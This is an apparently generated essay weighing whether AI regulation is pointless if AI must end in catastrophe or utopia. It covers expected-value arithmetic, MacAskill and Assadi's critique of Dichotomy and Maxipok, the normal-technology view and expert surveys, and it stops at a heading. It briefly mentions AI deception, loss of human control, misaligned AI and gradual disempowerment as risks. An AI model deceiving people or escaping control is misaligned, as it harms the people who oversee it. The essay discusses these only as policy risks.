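# Whether AI regulation is justified when outcomes could be catastrophic or utopian

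## The argument that regulation is pointless

AI regulation consists of binding public rules on building, selling or using artificial intelligence. Some are narrow, such as a duty on chatbot companies to protect children who use their products. Others would affect the industry's central work, such as a legal limit on training the strongest models. People mostly debate these rules as they debate rules for cars or banks, by asking whom a rule would protect and what its drawbacks would be. A less familiar objection is that regulation is pointless because AI will soon either destroy humanity or bring an age of plenty, laws won't affect which one happens, and whatever they achieve in the meantime will hardly matter.

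In this argument, advanced AI means AI that matches or exceeds the best human experts at nearly all intellectual work, and superintelligence means advanced AI that far exceeds them. A catastrophe is human extinction or a permanent loss of comparable size, such as a lasting loss of human control over the future. Utopia is a lasting future of great abundance, health and freedom that advanced AI makes possible. The interim period is the time between now and either of these extreme outcomes, if one comes. An intermediate harm is a harm from AI that falls short of catastrophe and occurs before any extreme outcome, or without one, such as a town losing its main employer to automation.

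### The three premises

The pointlessness argument then runs as follows.

1. Advanced AI is coming, and it ends in catastrophe or utopia.
2. Rules cannot change which of the two comes.
3. What happens before the ending is too brief or too small to matter.

Therefore, regulation is not worth making.

Each premise has some support. Several companies are openly trying to build advanced AI. Legislatures are slow, and a law that binds firms in one country leaves their rivals elsewhere free to continue. Unprecedented wealth and medical progress might make up for much of what people suffered before a good outcome, while a catastrophe that killed everyone would leave no one to benefit from consumer protection laws.

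The argument is also valid. If all three premises are true, a rule does no good that counts, and since every rule has some drawback, none is worth making. Anyone defending regulation against the argument has to deny a premise.

The opening premise bundles two predictions, that advanced AI will arrive and that nothing between the extremes can follow it. Plenty of people accept the arrival and doubt the fork. (The philosopher William MacAskill and his co-author Guive Assadi use the name Dichotomy for a close relative of the fork, the claim that the value of possible futures clusters strongly at two points, whatever we do.)

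### What a rule is worth

A simple formula makes it easier to see how much work each premise has to do:

> Value of a rule = (cut in the probability of catastrophe × difference in value between the two endings) + (yearly benefit in the interim × years) − cost

The rule's net value is *V* = Δ*p* × (*U* − *C*) + *b* × *T* − *K*. Here *U* and *C* are the values of utopia and catastrophe, Δ*p* is how much the rule lowers the probability of catastrophe, *b* is the good it does in each interim year, and *T* is the number of those years. The last term, *K*, is the value lost through compliance, useful products that firms never sell, and any delay to a good outcome.

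The formula gives the expected value, which is the sum of each possible outcome's value multiplied by its probability. If catastrophe has probability *p* and value *C*, and the only alternative is utopia, with value *U*, the expected value is *p* × *C* + (1 − *p*) × *U*. Lowering *p* by Δ*p* raises the probability of utopia by the same amount, so the expected value rises by Δ*p* × (*U* − *C*).

To illustrate with invented numbers, let one unit be the value of one year of the world as it is now. Suppose catastrophe is worth nothing and utopia would last a thousand years, ending at a fixed date, with each year worth ten units. Utopia is then worth 10,000 units more than catastrophe. A rule that reduces value by 0.001 units a year for ten years causes a total loss of 0.01 units. Lowering the probability of catastrophe by one in a million would offset that loss.

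Suppose the same rule also delays the good ending by a month, and the two endings are equally likely. The expected loss from the delay is 0.375 units, which is nine units a year for a twelfth of a year, multiplied by a probability of one half. That is far more than the direct cost, and the rule now has to cut the probability of catastrophe by about 4 in 100,000 to break even. (This leaves out the small gain of an extra month of ordinary life if the ending turns out to be bad.) The worry about slowing AI down therefore has a real basis, but a fairly slight reduction in risk can outweigh the loss if the endings are as far apart as the argument supposes.

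To conclude that regulation is pointless, a defender has to put both its effect on the ending and its interim benefits near zero. Premise 2 addresses the ending. If Δ*p* is zero, multiplying it by the gap between utopia and catastrophe gives zero, however large the gap is. That leaves *b* × *T* − *K*, so the interim benefits should be compared only with the rule's cost. Premise 3 is appealing because those benefits look tiny next to the gap between the endings, but that gap is no longer in the sum. Suppose the invented rule, without the delay, improves each of the ten years by two thousandths of a year's value. The gain is 0.02 units, which is only two millionths of the gap but twice the rule's cost, so by the formula the rule is worth making.

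A defender could answer that the rule would delay utopia, and that the loss from even a short delay would far outweigh a gain of that size. This might be right for a limit on training the strongest models, but it is hard to see how it could apply to a duty to keep a chatbot from coaching a fourteen-year-old in self-harm.

On its own, premise 1 supports the opposite of the argument's conclusion. The further apart the two outcomes are, the smaller the shift in probability needed to justify a rule, so the people most convinced that the future will be either catastrophic or utopian have the most reason to look for rules that could change the odds even slightly. The argument therefore depends on great confidence in premise 2. Someone who doubts that regulation would help, but gives it one chance in a thousand of lowering the risk by one in a hundred, still expects ten times the reduction that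 the cheap rule in the example needs to break even.

Some people do accept the fork and draw this other conclusion. *We're all in this together* is a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for people trying to do as much good as they can. It reduces the future to a race between two engineering problems, how to build a superintelligent AI and how to build one aligned with human interests. According to the post, everyone dies if the first problem is solved before the second, and everyone gets utopia if the second is solved first. It calls these outcomes "pretty much the only two attractors". The post also comes close to accepting premise 3, since it calls money and power spent on anything else "completely useless", except possibly for the next five years or so. Yet it concludes that the one thing worth doing is influencing which problem gets solved first. It recommends persuasion,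 because it considers the people running AI companies mistaken rather than malicious, and does not discuss law.

A reader commenting under the post agrees with it and proposes a worldwide pause on general AI, lasting decades and strictly enforced by governments. *AI regulation may be more important than AI*, another Forum post by a writer worried about extinction, also arrives at regulation, but for a different reason. People in AI safety used to discuss a "pivotal act", in which one aligned superintelligence would stop anyone from ever building an unsafe one. That idea has become less popular, and laboratories and governments now think about non-proliferation and regulation, which leaves rules to do what the pivotal act was supposed to do.

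### Pointless, unenforceable or harmful

The commenter who wants a pause of several decades also thinks there is practically no chance of an effective one, and that an ineffective ban would push research underground and make matters worse. People often confuse these two further objections with the claim that regulation is pointless, but the formula helps to distinguish them.

Regulation is pointless, in the sense of the argument above, if it would do no good that counts even with full compliance. It is unenforceable if people would not obey it, so that a rule that would have lowered the risk if obeyed lowers it by little or nothing in practice. It is harmful if its effects are bad, either because it has a high cost or because Δ*p* has the wrong sign, meaning that the rule makes catastrophe more likely.

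Unenforceability can support premise 2, but how strongly depends on the rule. A government may be unable to find a secret training run on another continent, but it can find a company that sells an app to its own citizens. The claim that regulation is harmful contradicts the pointlessness argument, because a rule that ruins the outcome does affect it.

*Regulatory Capture Won't Stop the Singularity*, a libertarian commentary from the Garrison Center, combines the practical objections to regulation. (The singularity is the supposed moment when AI begins to improve faster than people can follow or control.) It argues that under a global framework, some governments would ignore the rules openly, others would evade them in secret, and the best evaders would get the benefits of AI soonest. On this account, the only thing regulation would do well is protect the current big companies from competition,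 because the experts in charge would move between regulatory and industry jobs. Regulation would therefore do harm without changing whether AI turns out to be catastrophic or utopian. This is close to a claim that regulation is pointless, but it depends on how governments and regulators behave, so differently designed rules or agencies could in principle overcome the objections.

The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen makes the best-known case that regulation does harm in *Why AI Will Save the World* (2023). He considers five fears: that AI will kill everyone, ruin society, take all the jobs, produce crippling inequality, or help bad people do bad things. He accepts only the last. He calls the fear of extinction a category error because, he argues, AI is mathematics and code that people own and control, with none of the drives that evolution gave to living things.

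Andreessen's objection to regulation borrows an old idea from economics about the American prohibition of alcohol. Sincere reformers, the "Baptists", wanted the ban for moral reasons, while "bootleggers" wanted it because they would make a fortune selling illegal drink. In the AI debate, Andreessen argues, the Baptists are the people who sincerely fear disaster, and the bootleggers are chief executives who would profit from a government-approved cartel shielded from start-ups and open-source competitors. He argues that the bootleggers usually win, and gives the example of the Dodd-Frank Act, the American banking reform of 2010. Reformers wanted to break up banks that were "too big to fail", but the same banks are now much larger. He also fears that China will reach global dominance in AI while the West holds itself back.

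Andreessen also argues that enforcing a ban on AI would take a world government watching every computer, because anyone can learn to build AI from free courses and open-source code, whereas plutonium is hard to get. He applies this argument only to bans, not to all rules. He says that crimes committed with AI are already crimes, and that if someone finds a harmful use the law misses, "we ban that use". He also wants governments to work with industry on defences against cyberattacks and biological weapons. In notes on a copy of the essay, the writer Alan Jacobs points out that Andreessen is calling for a lot of public action for someone so resistant to public control.

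So Andreessen should not be counted among those who think regulation is pointless. He writes that what people permit AI to do will "matter perhaps more than anything else has ever mattered", which is close to the opposite of premise 2. He also rejects the fork. *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (Andreessen, 2023), published four months after the essay, declares a belief in "not Utopia, but also not Apocalypse" and holds that change happens only at the margin. His strongest claim about the harm of regulation is also in the manifesto, where he says that any slowing of AI will cause deaths that better medicine or safer cars could have prevented. That claim belongs under *K* and deserves a serious estimate. But it applies to rules that slow useful AI, and the worry about cartels applies to rules that only large firms can afford to follow, so neither is an objection to a rule that avoids both problems.

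### Who holds the premises

No prominent writer defends all three premises together. Writers assert one premise alone, or two without drawing the conclusion, and some of the best evidence that anyone reasons this way comes from critics of the reasoning. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, argues in *The AGI Mythology* that the promise of imminent human-level AI is skewing many debates about the technology's effects on society. Molly Kinder, who studied AI and work at the Brookings Institution, says in Platformer's *How to help knowledge workers who lose their jobs to AI* that people who expect abundance soon dismiss her proposals for the interim. Frazier (2026) remarks in *The AI Future* that both extremes disempower citizens.

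The closest thing to a public defence of premise 2 comes from Mechanize, a company that wants to automate the whole economy. *The future of AI is already written* (Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil, 2025) argues that physical constraints and economic incentives have, to a first approximation, already settled the course of civilisation, and that societies discover technologies in a fixed order more than they choose them. For example, Charles Martin Hall and Paul Héroult independently developed the same process for smelting aluminium in 1886, on opposite sides of the Atlantic. Lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for nearly identical telephones on the same day.

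They also argue that attempts to hold back a technology with large and quick advantages tend to fail. Britain outlawed the export of industrial machinery in the early nineteenth century, but smugglers got the designs out. American restrictions on strong encryption collapsed within five years in the 1990s. They don't count nuclear power as a counterexample, because countries that gave it up could burn coal and gas instead. They consider nuclear weapons a fairer test, because these had no substitute, and many countries built them.

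This argument strongly supports the claim that advanced AI will arrive, but gives much weaker support to premise 2, which concerns what happens once the technology exists. We can't infer from two men inventing the telephone at once whether governments could regulate telephone companies. Barnett and colleagues accept that "delaying or regulating its use may be possible" even where doing without a technology is not. They also don't predict a fork. They expect abundance, longer lives and an end to much suffering, and they oppose delay because it would postpone these things, which is an argument about the harm of delay rather than its feasibility. In *Technocalvinism*, Luke Drago disputes even the determinism, arguing that differential technological development, meaning deliberately speeding up some technologies relative to others, is achievable.

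In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, also calls humanity's passage into an age of enormous technological power "inevitable". But he describes the passage as a test, and thinks it is deeply unclear whether our social and political systems are mature enough to handle that power. Since he considers the result open, his use of "inevitable" doesn't support the claim that rules cannot matter.

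Matthew Yglesias's February 2026 Slow Boring column, *A.I. progress is giving me writer’s block*, illustrates the mood behind premise 3. Yglesias had wanted to write about teachers. American schools once employed many brilliant women at low pay because other professions were largely closed to them, and the schools lost that talent when those professions opened. If AI now cuts the demand for lawyers and accountants, some of the talent might return. But the same AI might also reduce the value of a traditional education, and any shift in who becomes a teacher would take so long that AI would have changed everything again before it was complete. Yglesias concluded that questions about nearly every medium-run policy "collapse into arguments about the future trajectory of A.I."

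Yglesias's column is about the difficulty of writing useful columns and barely discusses regulation, so it doesn't argue that regulation is pointless. Its two scenarios also differ from catastrophe and utopia. In one, AI levels off as one more very important invention, which would be neither, and in the other it grows into superintelligence. An earlier Slow Boring column, *Politicians need to take AI progress seriously*, sets out three possibilities: AI progress could stall, bring on a singularity or global doom, or produce a "normal" economic transformation with large gains and large losses. Yglesias says that in the last case, how well policy handles the losses makes a huge difference. House fires, for example, are no longer a leading national worry in America because people set up fire departments and wrote building codes.

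The economist Brad DeLong answered the February column somewhat impatiently in *Reacting to Matt Yglesias's Confession*, partly with a forecast. He estimates that since about 1875, each generation has seen roughly a fifth of the economy upended while the rest improved by about a quarter. He sees AI as the latest upheaval, this time affecting people who write for a living. He expects it to provide plain-language access to databases and very powerful classification tools, both immensely valuable, but not a "Digital God". This forecast now looks somewhat too modest, because AI can do more than look things up. In June 2026, Platformer reported that the academic Ethan Mollick had described a new model that could work for up to a dozen hours on a specification several pages long.

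DeLong's other point does not depend on the forecast. He writes that what people do about their problems over the next decade matters to them, and that much of it consists of preparing whoever will face the problems of the decade after. Giving up because everything might be overturned helps nobody, and so is "almost surely not rational". Someone certain that the world will end or be transformed within ten years could discount the preparation, but would still have to live through those ten years. Yglesias is not certain, and this makes the case for giving up even weaker, because as long as a plateau remains possible, the teachers and the children in their classrooms may be there for a long time.

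## Whether the future of AI has only two possible outcomes

The evidence that AI will change the world more than any earlier technology is much better than the evidence that the result must be either wonderful or terrible. People who believe AI will end in catastrophe or utopia usually start from the first, more modest claim. It is easy to assume that the second, separate claim follows from it.

*AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) reports interviews with 25 leading researchers from AI companies and universities. Many of them expected AI to have a greater impact than all previous technological revolutions. Twenty counted the automation of AI research among the most severe and urgent risks, because systems that improve AI could speed up the development of their successors. The academics were more sceptical about explosive growth than the researchers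 at leading companies, but it is reasonable to expect extreme events.

The Industrial Revolution was also extreme, but its results were mixed. It brought child labour, colonial conquest, sewers and cheap clothes, in proportions that varied greatly between countries. Premise 1 holds only if the outcome itself must be either catastrophic or utopian, however dramatic the events that lead to it.

### Dichotomy and Maxipok

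MacAskill and Assadi call this all-or-nothing claim Dichotomy and define it in *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), a paper from the research group Forethought. Their definition concerns "the difference that human-originating intelligent life makes to the value of the universe". Suppose we listed every possible future with its probability and worked out this difference for each. Dichotomy is the claim that the resulting distribution is "very strongly bimodal, no matter what actions we take". That is, whatever we do, the distribution has two peaks, with a good share of the probability on futures worth little or nothing, another good share on futures of very high value, and hardly any in between.

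A well-known principle for doing good depends on this picture. The philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed Maxipok, a rule of thumb that people pursuing the impartial good should maximise the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome that avoids existential catastrophe. By existential catastrophe he means the premature extinction of Earth-originating intelligent life, or a permanent and drastic loss of its potential. He has also said that thinking in terms of existential risk works best if the likely futures are nearly all either very good or very bad, and is less useful if they vary continuously from bad to good.

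Getting from Dichotomy to Maxipok also requires assuming that people can meaningfully change the probability of ending up in the bad cluster, and that differences within a cluster are tiny compared with the gap between the clusters. The first assumption contradicts premise 2, so Bostrom and a defender of the pointlessness argument draw opposite conclusions from the same picture of the future.

MacAskill and Assadi reject the picture itself. They split the value of any action into two parts, treating a catastrophe as worth zero:

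> Value of an action = (rise in the chance of avoiding catastrophe × value of the future if we avoid it) + (new chance of avoiding catastrophe × rise in the value of that future)

In symbols, this is (*P*ₓ − *P*ᵦ) × *K*ᵦ + *P*ₓ × (*K*ₓ − *K*ᵦ). *P* is the probability of avoiding existential catastrophe, *K* is the expected value of the future if we avoid it, *x* marks the action, and *b* marks the baseline of doing nothing useful. They call the first term existential impact and the second trajectory impact.

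Their main example is a world in which small terrorist groups could use bioweapons to kill everyone. A strong world government would cut the risk of extinction this century from 1% to 0%, but it would also lock in more authoritarian control and make civilisation 5% less valuable at all future times. If the future without that government is worth one unit, the government's existential impact is 0.01 × 1 = 0.01 and its trajectory impact is 1 × −0.05 = −0.05, a net loss of 0.04 units. Under Maxipok, the world government is still the better choice, because only the existential impact counts.

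The same split exposes a gap in the pointlessness argument. Even if premise 2 were true, a rule could still be worth making because it improves a future in which humanity would survive anyway. Only Dichotomy, or something close to it, rules this out.

### Three reasons to expect two clusters

Bostrom's own reason is that many sufficiently good civilisations would drift over time towards the best possible course. MacAskill and Assadi compare this to gravity, which pulls in objects that come close enough to a planet, while others escape. On this view, any society good enough to reach 1% of possible value would eventually reach about 90%.

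An economic version of the argument starts from the idea that people's appetite for private luxuries fades as they get richer, while their wish to do good may fade much more slowly or not at all. Suppose someone spends *x* on themselves and *y* on doing good, and their satisfaction is 1,000 × ln(*x*) + *y*. They will spend the first 1,000 units on themselves and the rest on doing good. With a million units, they will give 99.9% to good causes, even though they would spend everything on themselves if they had only 1,000. On this argument, if our descendants are extremely rich, they will spend most of their resources on doing good even if they care only slightly about morality.

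MacAskill and Assadi reply that some selfish wants don't fade. A person might want to live as long as possible, or to collect star systems as a hobby. The wish to be the richest person alive can be satisfied for only one person, so the others who have it keep competing. People who do spend their fortunes on morality may have the wrong morality, and build endless temples to a favoured god. MacAskill and Assadi also imagine an immortal dictator with all the power in the world, who might learn what is good and not care, or might avoid moral arguments for fear of being persuaded. This seems decisive against the idea that every surviving society converges. It is less damaging to the hope that a free society would improve over a very long time, but that hope already depends on which kind of society survives.

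Outcomes would also fall into two clusters if the best possible future were not much better than a merely good one. Most of us would not give up a restored Earth with a hundred billion happy people, free and at peace, for a gamble with a 99.9% risk of painless extinction and a 0.1% chance of something even better. This suggests that such a world is already a good part of the way to the best possible one. If so, nearly any decent future is close to the best possible, and the main alternative is extinction.

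This works only if the ceiling sits in a fairly narrow range, low enough for most futures to get near it but high enough that the present world isn't already there. The more serious problem is that a world of extreme suffering seems to get worse without limit as it gets bigger. Badness therefore has no matching floor, and futures could be spread anywhere from zero down to terrible. MacAskill and Assadi argue that, with about 10²² star systems within reach, a cosmos devoted to suffering would be so much worse than utopia is good that even a 1 in 10²² chance of it would make human survival a bad bet. Someone who accepts the low ceiling might then have to favour extinction, contrary to Maxipok.

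The last argument doesn't depend on convergence or a ceiling. Perhaps one way of using matter and energy produces far more value than almost any other that people are likely to choose. MacAskill and Assadi call this hypothetical best product "valorium". For someone who thinks that only pleasure matters, it might be the kind of computer that generates the most pleasure per joule. A future that made anything else would be worth almost nothing compared with the enormous value of one that made valorium. In their precise version, the other good uses must average less than a thousandth of the value of the best.

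The evidence on whether the best possible experiences are far better than other very good ones is rather thin. Bertrand Russell wrote that he would often have given up the rest of his life for a few hours of the ecstasy of love. In one survey, over half the respondents rated their most intense experience at least twice as intense as their second most intense. But perceived brightness, loudness and weight rise only with roughly the logarithm of the physical stimulus, and pleasure may work similarly. Most people would also prefer ten years as good as the best moments of their lives to a 0.1% chance of ten years of the best experience possible, which suggests that they don't think the latter is a thousand times better. MacAskill and Assadi are agnostic. They do reject the argument that nearly all likely arrangements of matter are worthless because nearly all possible ones are, since nearly all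 possible arrangements also fail to be cars, yet companies make cars.

### Two arguments against Dichotomy

Even if valorium exists, different groups may control different parts of the future, and only some may put their resources to the best possible use. If one such group holds 30% of all resources and the rest produces very little of value, the future is worth about 30% of the best possible one. The share could just as well be 10% or 70%. A single person may also split their resources between selfish and good ends. Small changes in how resources are divided therefore change the future's value only slightly, which Dichotomy rules out.

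The other argument starts from doubt about all these theories. Someone who gives some credence to Dichotomy and some to a rival theory should average the two distributions, and the average will usually have plenty of probability in the middle. For example, on a hypothetical scale from 0 (worthless) to 100 (the best possible future), the rival theory might have a single peak around 50.

| Value of the future | If Dichotomy is true | If there is a single peak | Equal credence in each | 80% credence in Dichotomy |
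| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 to 10 | 48% | 5% | 26.5% | 39.4% |
| 10 to 90 | 4% | 90% | 47% | 21.2% |
| 90 to 100 | 48% | 5% | 26.5% | 39.4% |

With equal credence, nearly half the probability lies in the middle. Someone who is 80% sure of Dichotomy still puts a fifth of the probability there. To keep the middle below 5%, they would have to be almost 99% sure, and it is hard to see how anyone could be that sure about the long-run psychology of civilisations and the mathematics of moral value.

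MacAskill and Assadi admit that the simple version of this argument assumes, without justification, that 100 means the same thing under both theories. If the best futures are worth a thousand times more under Dichotomy than under the rival theory, then on a shared scale everything the rival theory predicts is within 0.1% of zero. The equal mixture of the two theories now has 74% of its probability near the bottom, 24% near the top and only 2% between them, which is again close to what Dichotomy predicts.

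They answer that this way of comparing theories gives ever more weight to theories with ever higher stakes. If a theory deserves extra weight because the best outcome is a thousand times better than the ordinary ones, then one on which it is a hundred thousand times better deserves more, and one on which it is ten billion times better deserves more still. Our confidence in these theories doesn't fall fast enough to cancel the growing stakes, so the expected value ends up infinite or undefined. This is a good reason to distrust the method, though it doesn't establish that the stakes are equal. The argument from divided resources avoids the problem, so it is probably the better of the two.

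Even if Dichotomy is false, Maxipok could still be useful as a rule of thumb. It can go wrong in the world-government case and still help, if it is easier to tell what prevents extinction than what makes civilisation 5% better. A reader commenting on Forethought's *Against Maxipok*, MacAskill and Assadi's summary of their paper, doubts that it is easier, arguing that nobody knows whether slowing AI or pressing ahead would reduce the risk. Another possible defence is that the effects of everything short of an existential catastrophe fade over time. MacAskill and Assadi reply that lock-in this century is at least as likely as extinction. They add that if only extinction had lasting effects, that would support a different principle, which is to protect civilisation in some form, even an AI civilisation that had replaced us.

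### Futures between the extremes

Some futures between catastrophe and utopia can be described in some detail. In one, humanity survives under a dictatorship that advanced AI makes permanent. Life there could be anywhere from dreadful to quite good, depending mostly on what the ruler wanted. In another, AI cures diseases and does most of the work, but the owners of the strongest systems keep nearly all of the gains. Everyone else might be better off than they are now, or might live on whatever the owners chose to give them.

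A third possibility is that humans gradually lose influence without any single disaster, which would make it hard to say when the outcome became catastrophic. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) discusses the argument that power is spread as widely as it is today partly because economies, states and cultures need human work, thought and consent. Workers can strike, customers can shop elsewhere and citizens can vote. As AI replaces people in these roles, those threats may lose their force, even if nobody intends it and no law changes.

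Someone who thinks AI has only two possible outcomes can reply that every disappointing future is a catastrophe. Bostrom's concept of existential catastrophe does cover a stable global tyranny that never ends, and a future in which a misaligned AI keeps a few humans alive but makes almost nothing of value. But stretching the word to cover every disappointing future makes the two-outcome claim true by definition. "Catastrophe" would then include outcomes of very different value. A rule that made a permanent regime mild instead of brutal would do an enormous amount of good, even though the outcome would still count as a catastrophe.

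### AI as a normal technology

Some writers doubt that AI must lead to either catastrophe or utopia because they expect its effects to arrive slowly. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor set out this view in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025. They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so the label doesn't mean that AI is minor. They use it to describe current AI, to forecast AI's future, and to recommend treating AI as a tool that people can and should keep under control.

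Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish between inventing an AI method, building products with it and getting people to adopt them. A company can release a new model overnight, but a hospital may take years to approve a product based on it and rearrange the work of its staff. They therefore expect AI to take decades to transform the economy, with more and more of people's jobs consisting of controlling AI. They consider the usual idea of superintelligence incoherent. They also argue that drastic measures designed for superintelligence would make things much worse if AI turns out to be a normal technology, since its harms would then resemble those of earlier technologies, such as inequality. A review in Jotwell, an online journal of legal scholarship, points out that this argument does not extend to laws against present harms such as deepfakes.

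This is a serious alternative to premise 1, but it doesn't rule out extreme outcomes. Narayanan and Kapoor describe their forecast as the median outcome, which is compatible with a one-in-ten chance of extinction. They also give no probabilities and say that they don't know what would come afterwards.

Critics have disputed the forecast itself. *AI is not normal technology* argues that a gradual start does not show that AI is continuous with past technologies. In *AI is not a normal technology*, the blogger theahura (2026) reduces the dispute to whether AI will eventually do everything a person can do, and sees no reason why it wouldn't. If it does, theahura argues, there will be no jobs left for humans. Both objections have become stronger as AI has improved, and they make extreme events seem more likely. But they don't show that only two outcomes are possible, because the wealth of a world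 without jobs could go to everyone, to the citizens of two countries or to a few hundred shareholders.

In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor compare their view with *AI 2027*, a scenario from the AI Futures Project in which AI takes over AI research within a few years, and explain why a middle ground between the two is hard to find. Their latest statement nevertheless concedes more about AI's potential. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) call advanced AI transformative, expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly and take seriously the prospect of AI automating its own development. They still expect its effects to unfold at the pace of human and organisational change.

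The chart by Kapoor and colleagues has one axis for how seriously people take AI's potential and another for how seriously they take the bottlenecks between a capability and its effects. Many AI chief executives score high on the first and low on the second, because they expect superintelligence to overcome every obstacle. Kapoor and colleagues are somewhat surprised that some of the industry's fiercest critics score the same way. People in the opposite corner treat existing professions and institutions as fixed and want technology to fit around them. Kapoor and colleagues put themselves in the corner that takes both seriously. In medicine, for example, AI may speed up drug discovery while clinical trials still take years. They want to ask how trials could become faster without becoming less safe, which neither of the other camps pays much attention to.

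They also see a growing gap between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones. In their first tests of open-ended AI research, which they plan to repeat with better models, expert reviewers firmly rejected the papers that AI agents produced. This part of the case could soon be outdated, but the point about institutions would hold for longer. If the benefits of a powerful technology depend on hospitals, courts and regulators, the same technology can produce quite different results in different places.

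Other critics think the two-outcome view is popular because of the way people talk about AI. In *Artificial or 'Super Intelligent'?*, Sinha (2026) complains that panic about rogue minds and utopian hype both rest on broken metaphors that derail policy. In *The Stories We Govern By*, Oldenburg and Papyshev (2025) compared three manifesto-style texts, one each from camps that fear extinction, want to accelerate AI, or focus on present injustice. They argue that each camp treats the future as predetermined, which narrows policy debate to extreme scenarios. Three texts is a small sample, and one fits the thesis badly because, by Oldenburg and Papyshev's own account, the camp focused on present injustice sees AI as something people can reshape or refuse.

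### How experts spread their probabilities

If AI experts believed that the only possible outcomes were catastrophe and utopia, they would put nearly all of their probability on those two extremes. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the largest survey of these experts. In late 2023, 2,778 researchers who had published at six leading AI venues responded, about 15% of those contacted. For one question, respondents assumed that machines will some day do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, then divided 100% among possible long-run effects on humanity, from extremely good to extremely bad.

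Some 64% of respondents gave some probability to both extremes. This doesn't mean they expect only two possible outcomes, because someone can put 5% on each extreme and 90% in the middle. The median probability for an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, was 5%, and the mean was 9%, with 38% of respondents putting it at 10% or more. Two-thirds thought a good outcome more likely than a bad one, but nearly half of these optimists still gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad one.

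Earlier surveys show more clearly how much probability researchers give to moderate outcomes. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports that in 2016 the median researcher gave 20% to an extremely good outcome, 25% to a good one, 10% to a bad one and 5% to an extremely bad one. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) puts the median for a neutral outcome in that survey at 20%. These medians, which need not add up to 100%, total 55% for the three moderate outcomes and 25% for the two extremes. In a 2019 survey reported in *Forecasting AI Progress*, respondents gave an average of 18% to a neutral outcome and 16% to one that was bad on balance, so about a third of their probability went to outcomes that were neither good nor extremely bad.

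A believer in Dichotomy could object that the respondents were using an everyday scale, and that an outcome a computer scientist calls "good" might be worth almost nothing compared with the best possible use of the galaxy. That objection is fair, but Dichotomy then has to rest on the philosophical arguments, because surveys of AI researchers don't support it.

The estimates also vary with how the question is worded and who answers it. Grace and colleagues asked directly about extinction or similar disempowerment in three wordings, and the share of respondents who put the probability at 10% or more ranged from 41% to 51%. In a related study they cite, college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI differed by a factor of nearly a million depending on how the researchers phrased the question. Among forecasters whom Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* likens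 to junior AI professionals, three-quarters put the probability of extremely bad outcomes above 10%. A survey in *Do as I Say, Not as You Do* (2026) found 33% of AI practitioners favourable about AI's long-term impact, while the Pew Research Center had found 56% of experts favourable a year earlier.

Some prominent researchers have become more alarmed since these surveys. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) quotes the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, who now sees "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control very soon. In the same month, CBS News reported that a top researcher at Anthropic put the chance that AI "could kill all humans" above 10%. A 10% chance of extinction doesn't determine how the other 90% divides between utopia and everything short of it. People with such fears also usually think the outcome can still be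 changed. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a new survey in which more than half of the AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping work on the most advanced systems.

The most detailed recent evidence on moderate harms comes from Saeri and colleagues, who asked 272 experts about 24 kinds of AI risk in late 2025. They used the Delphi method, in which participants answer anonymously over several rounds, read one another's reasons and can revise their answers. For risks within their expertise, the experts estimated the probability of five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, in the years 2025 to 2030. The researchers also asked them to consider two scenarios, one in which governments and companies carry on as they are, and one in which they make practical, cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks.

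The experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing catastrophic harm if nothing changes. The highest figures were 21.5% for dangerous capabilities, such as deception or skill at designing weapons, and 21% for people using AI in weapons and cyberattacks. They gave concentration of power 18%. With practical efforts to reduce the risks, the first two figures fell to about 12% and only five risks stayed above 10%, although none fell below 5%. The study deliberately described those efforts only briefly, so the experts may have imagined quite different policies. It gives no overall probability that at least one such disaster will happen, and adding up the 24 figures wouldn't produce one, because one event could belong to several categories.

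"Catastrophic" had a much lower threshold in this study than in the pointlessness argument. It meant, for instance, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. Those would be among the worst events of the century, but humanity would survive and could recover, so most would be intermediate harms. The experts also gave substantial probability to lower levels of harm, which run from a handful of casualties to a million deaths. Saeri and colleagues take this to mean that the experts were more unsure about how large the harm would be than about whether it would happen.

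## Whether rules can change which outcome occurs

About eight billion people are alive today, so a rule that lowers the probability of human extinction by one in 10,000 saves 800,000 lives in expectation. Nobody could observe this saving. The rule has a one in 10,000 chance of saving everyone and otherwise makes no difference to whether humanity survives. Still, few ordinary safety laws can match its expected benefit, even without counting people who might be born later.

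Premise 2, that rules cannot change which outcome occurs, therefore requires their effect on the risk to be almost exactly zero. The expected number of lives saved would be less than one only if rules lowered the risk by less than one in eight billion. This is a much stronger claim than that rules work badly. A law that half the industry evades and that comes two years late could still lower the risk by one in ten thousand.

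By the same arithmetic, a rule that raises the risk by one in ten thousand causes 800,000 expected deaths. No experiment could detect so small a change in risk in either direction. A defender of premise 2 might therefore say that we have no idea whether a given rule helps or hurts, and should count its effect as zero. This is a better defence than claiming that laws are powerless, but it requires us to be equally ignorant about every possible rule. It is hard to believe that we have no idea whether a duty to protect a dangerous model from theft would help or hurt.

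In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026), the head of Anthropic, argues that the chance of disaster from AI depends on what developers do. He thinks people were wrong to imagine building AI as rolling "a set of grim cosmic dice" with fixed odds. Whether criminals can use a model to build a biological weapon depends on its developer's safeguards. Whether people lose control of it depends on how carefully the developer trains and inspects it, and on whether the developer will hold it back when something looks wrong. Amodei has a company to defend, but his argument is plausible. On this view, rules can affect which outcome occurs if they change what developers do.

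### Why rules might change nothing

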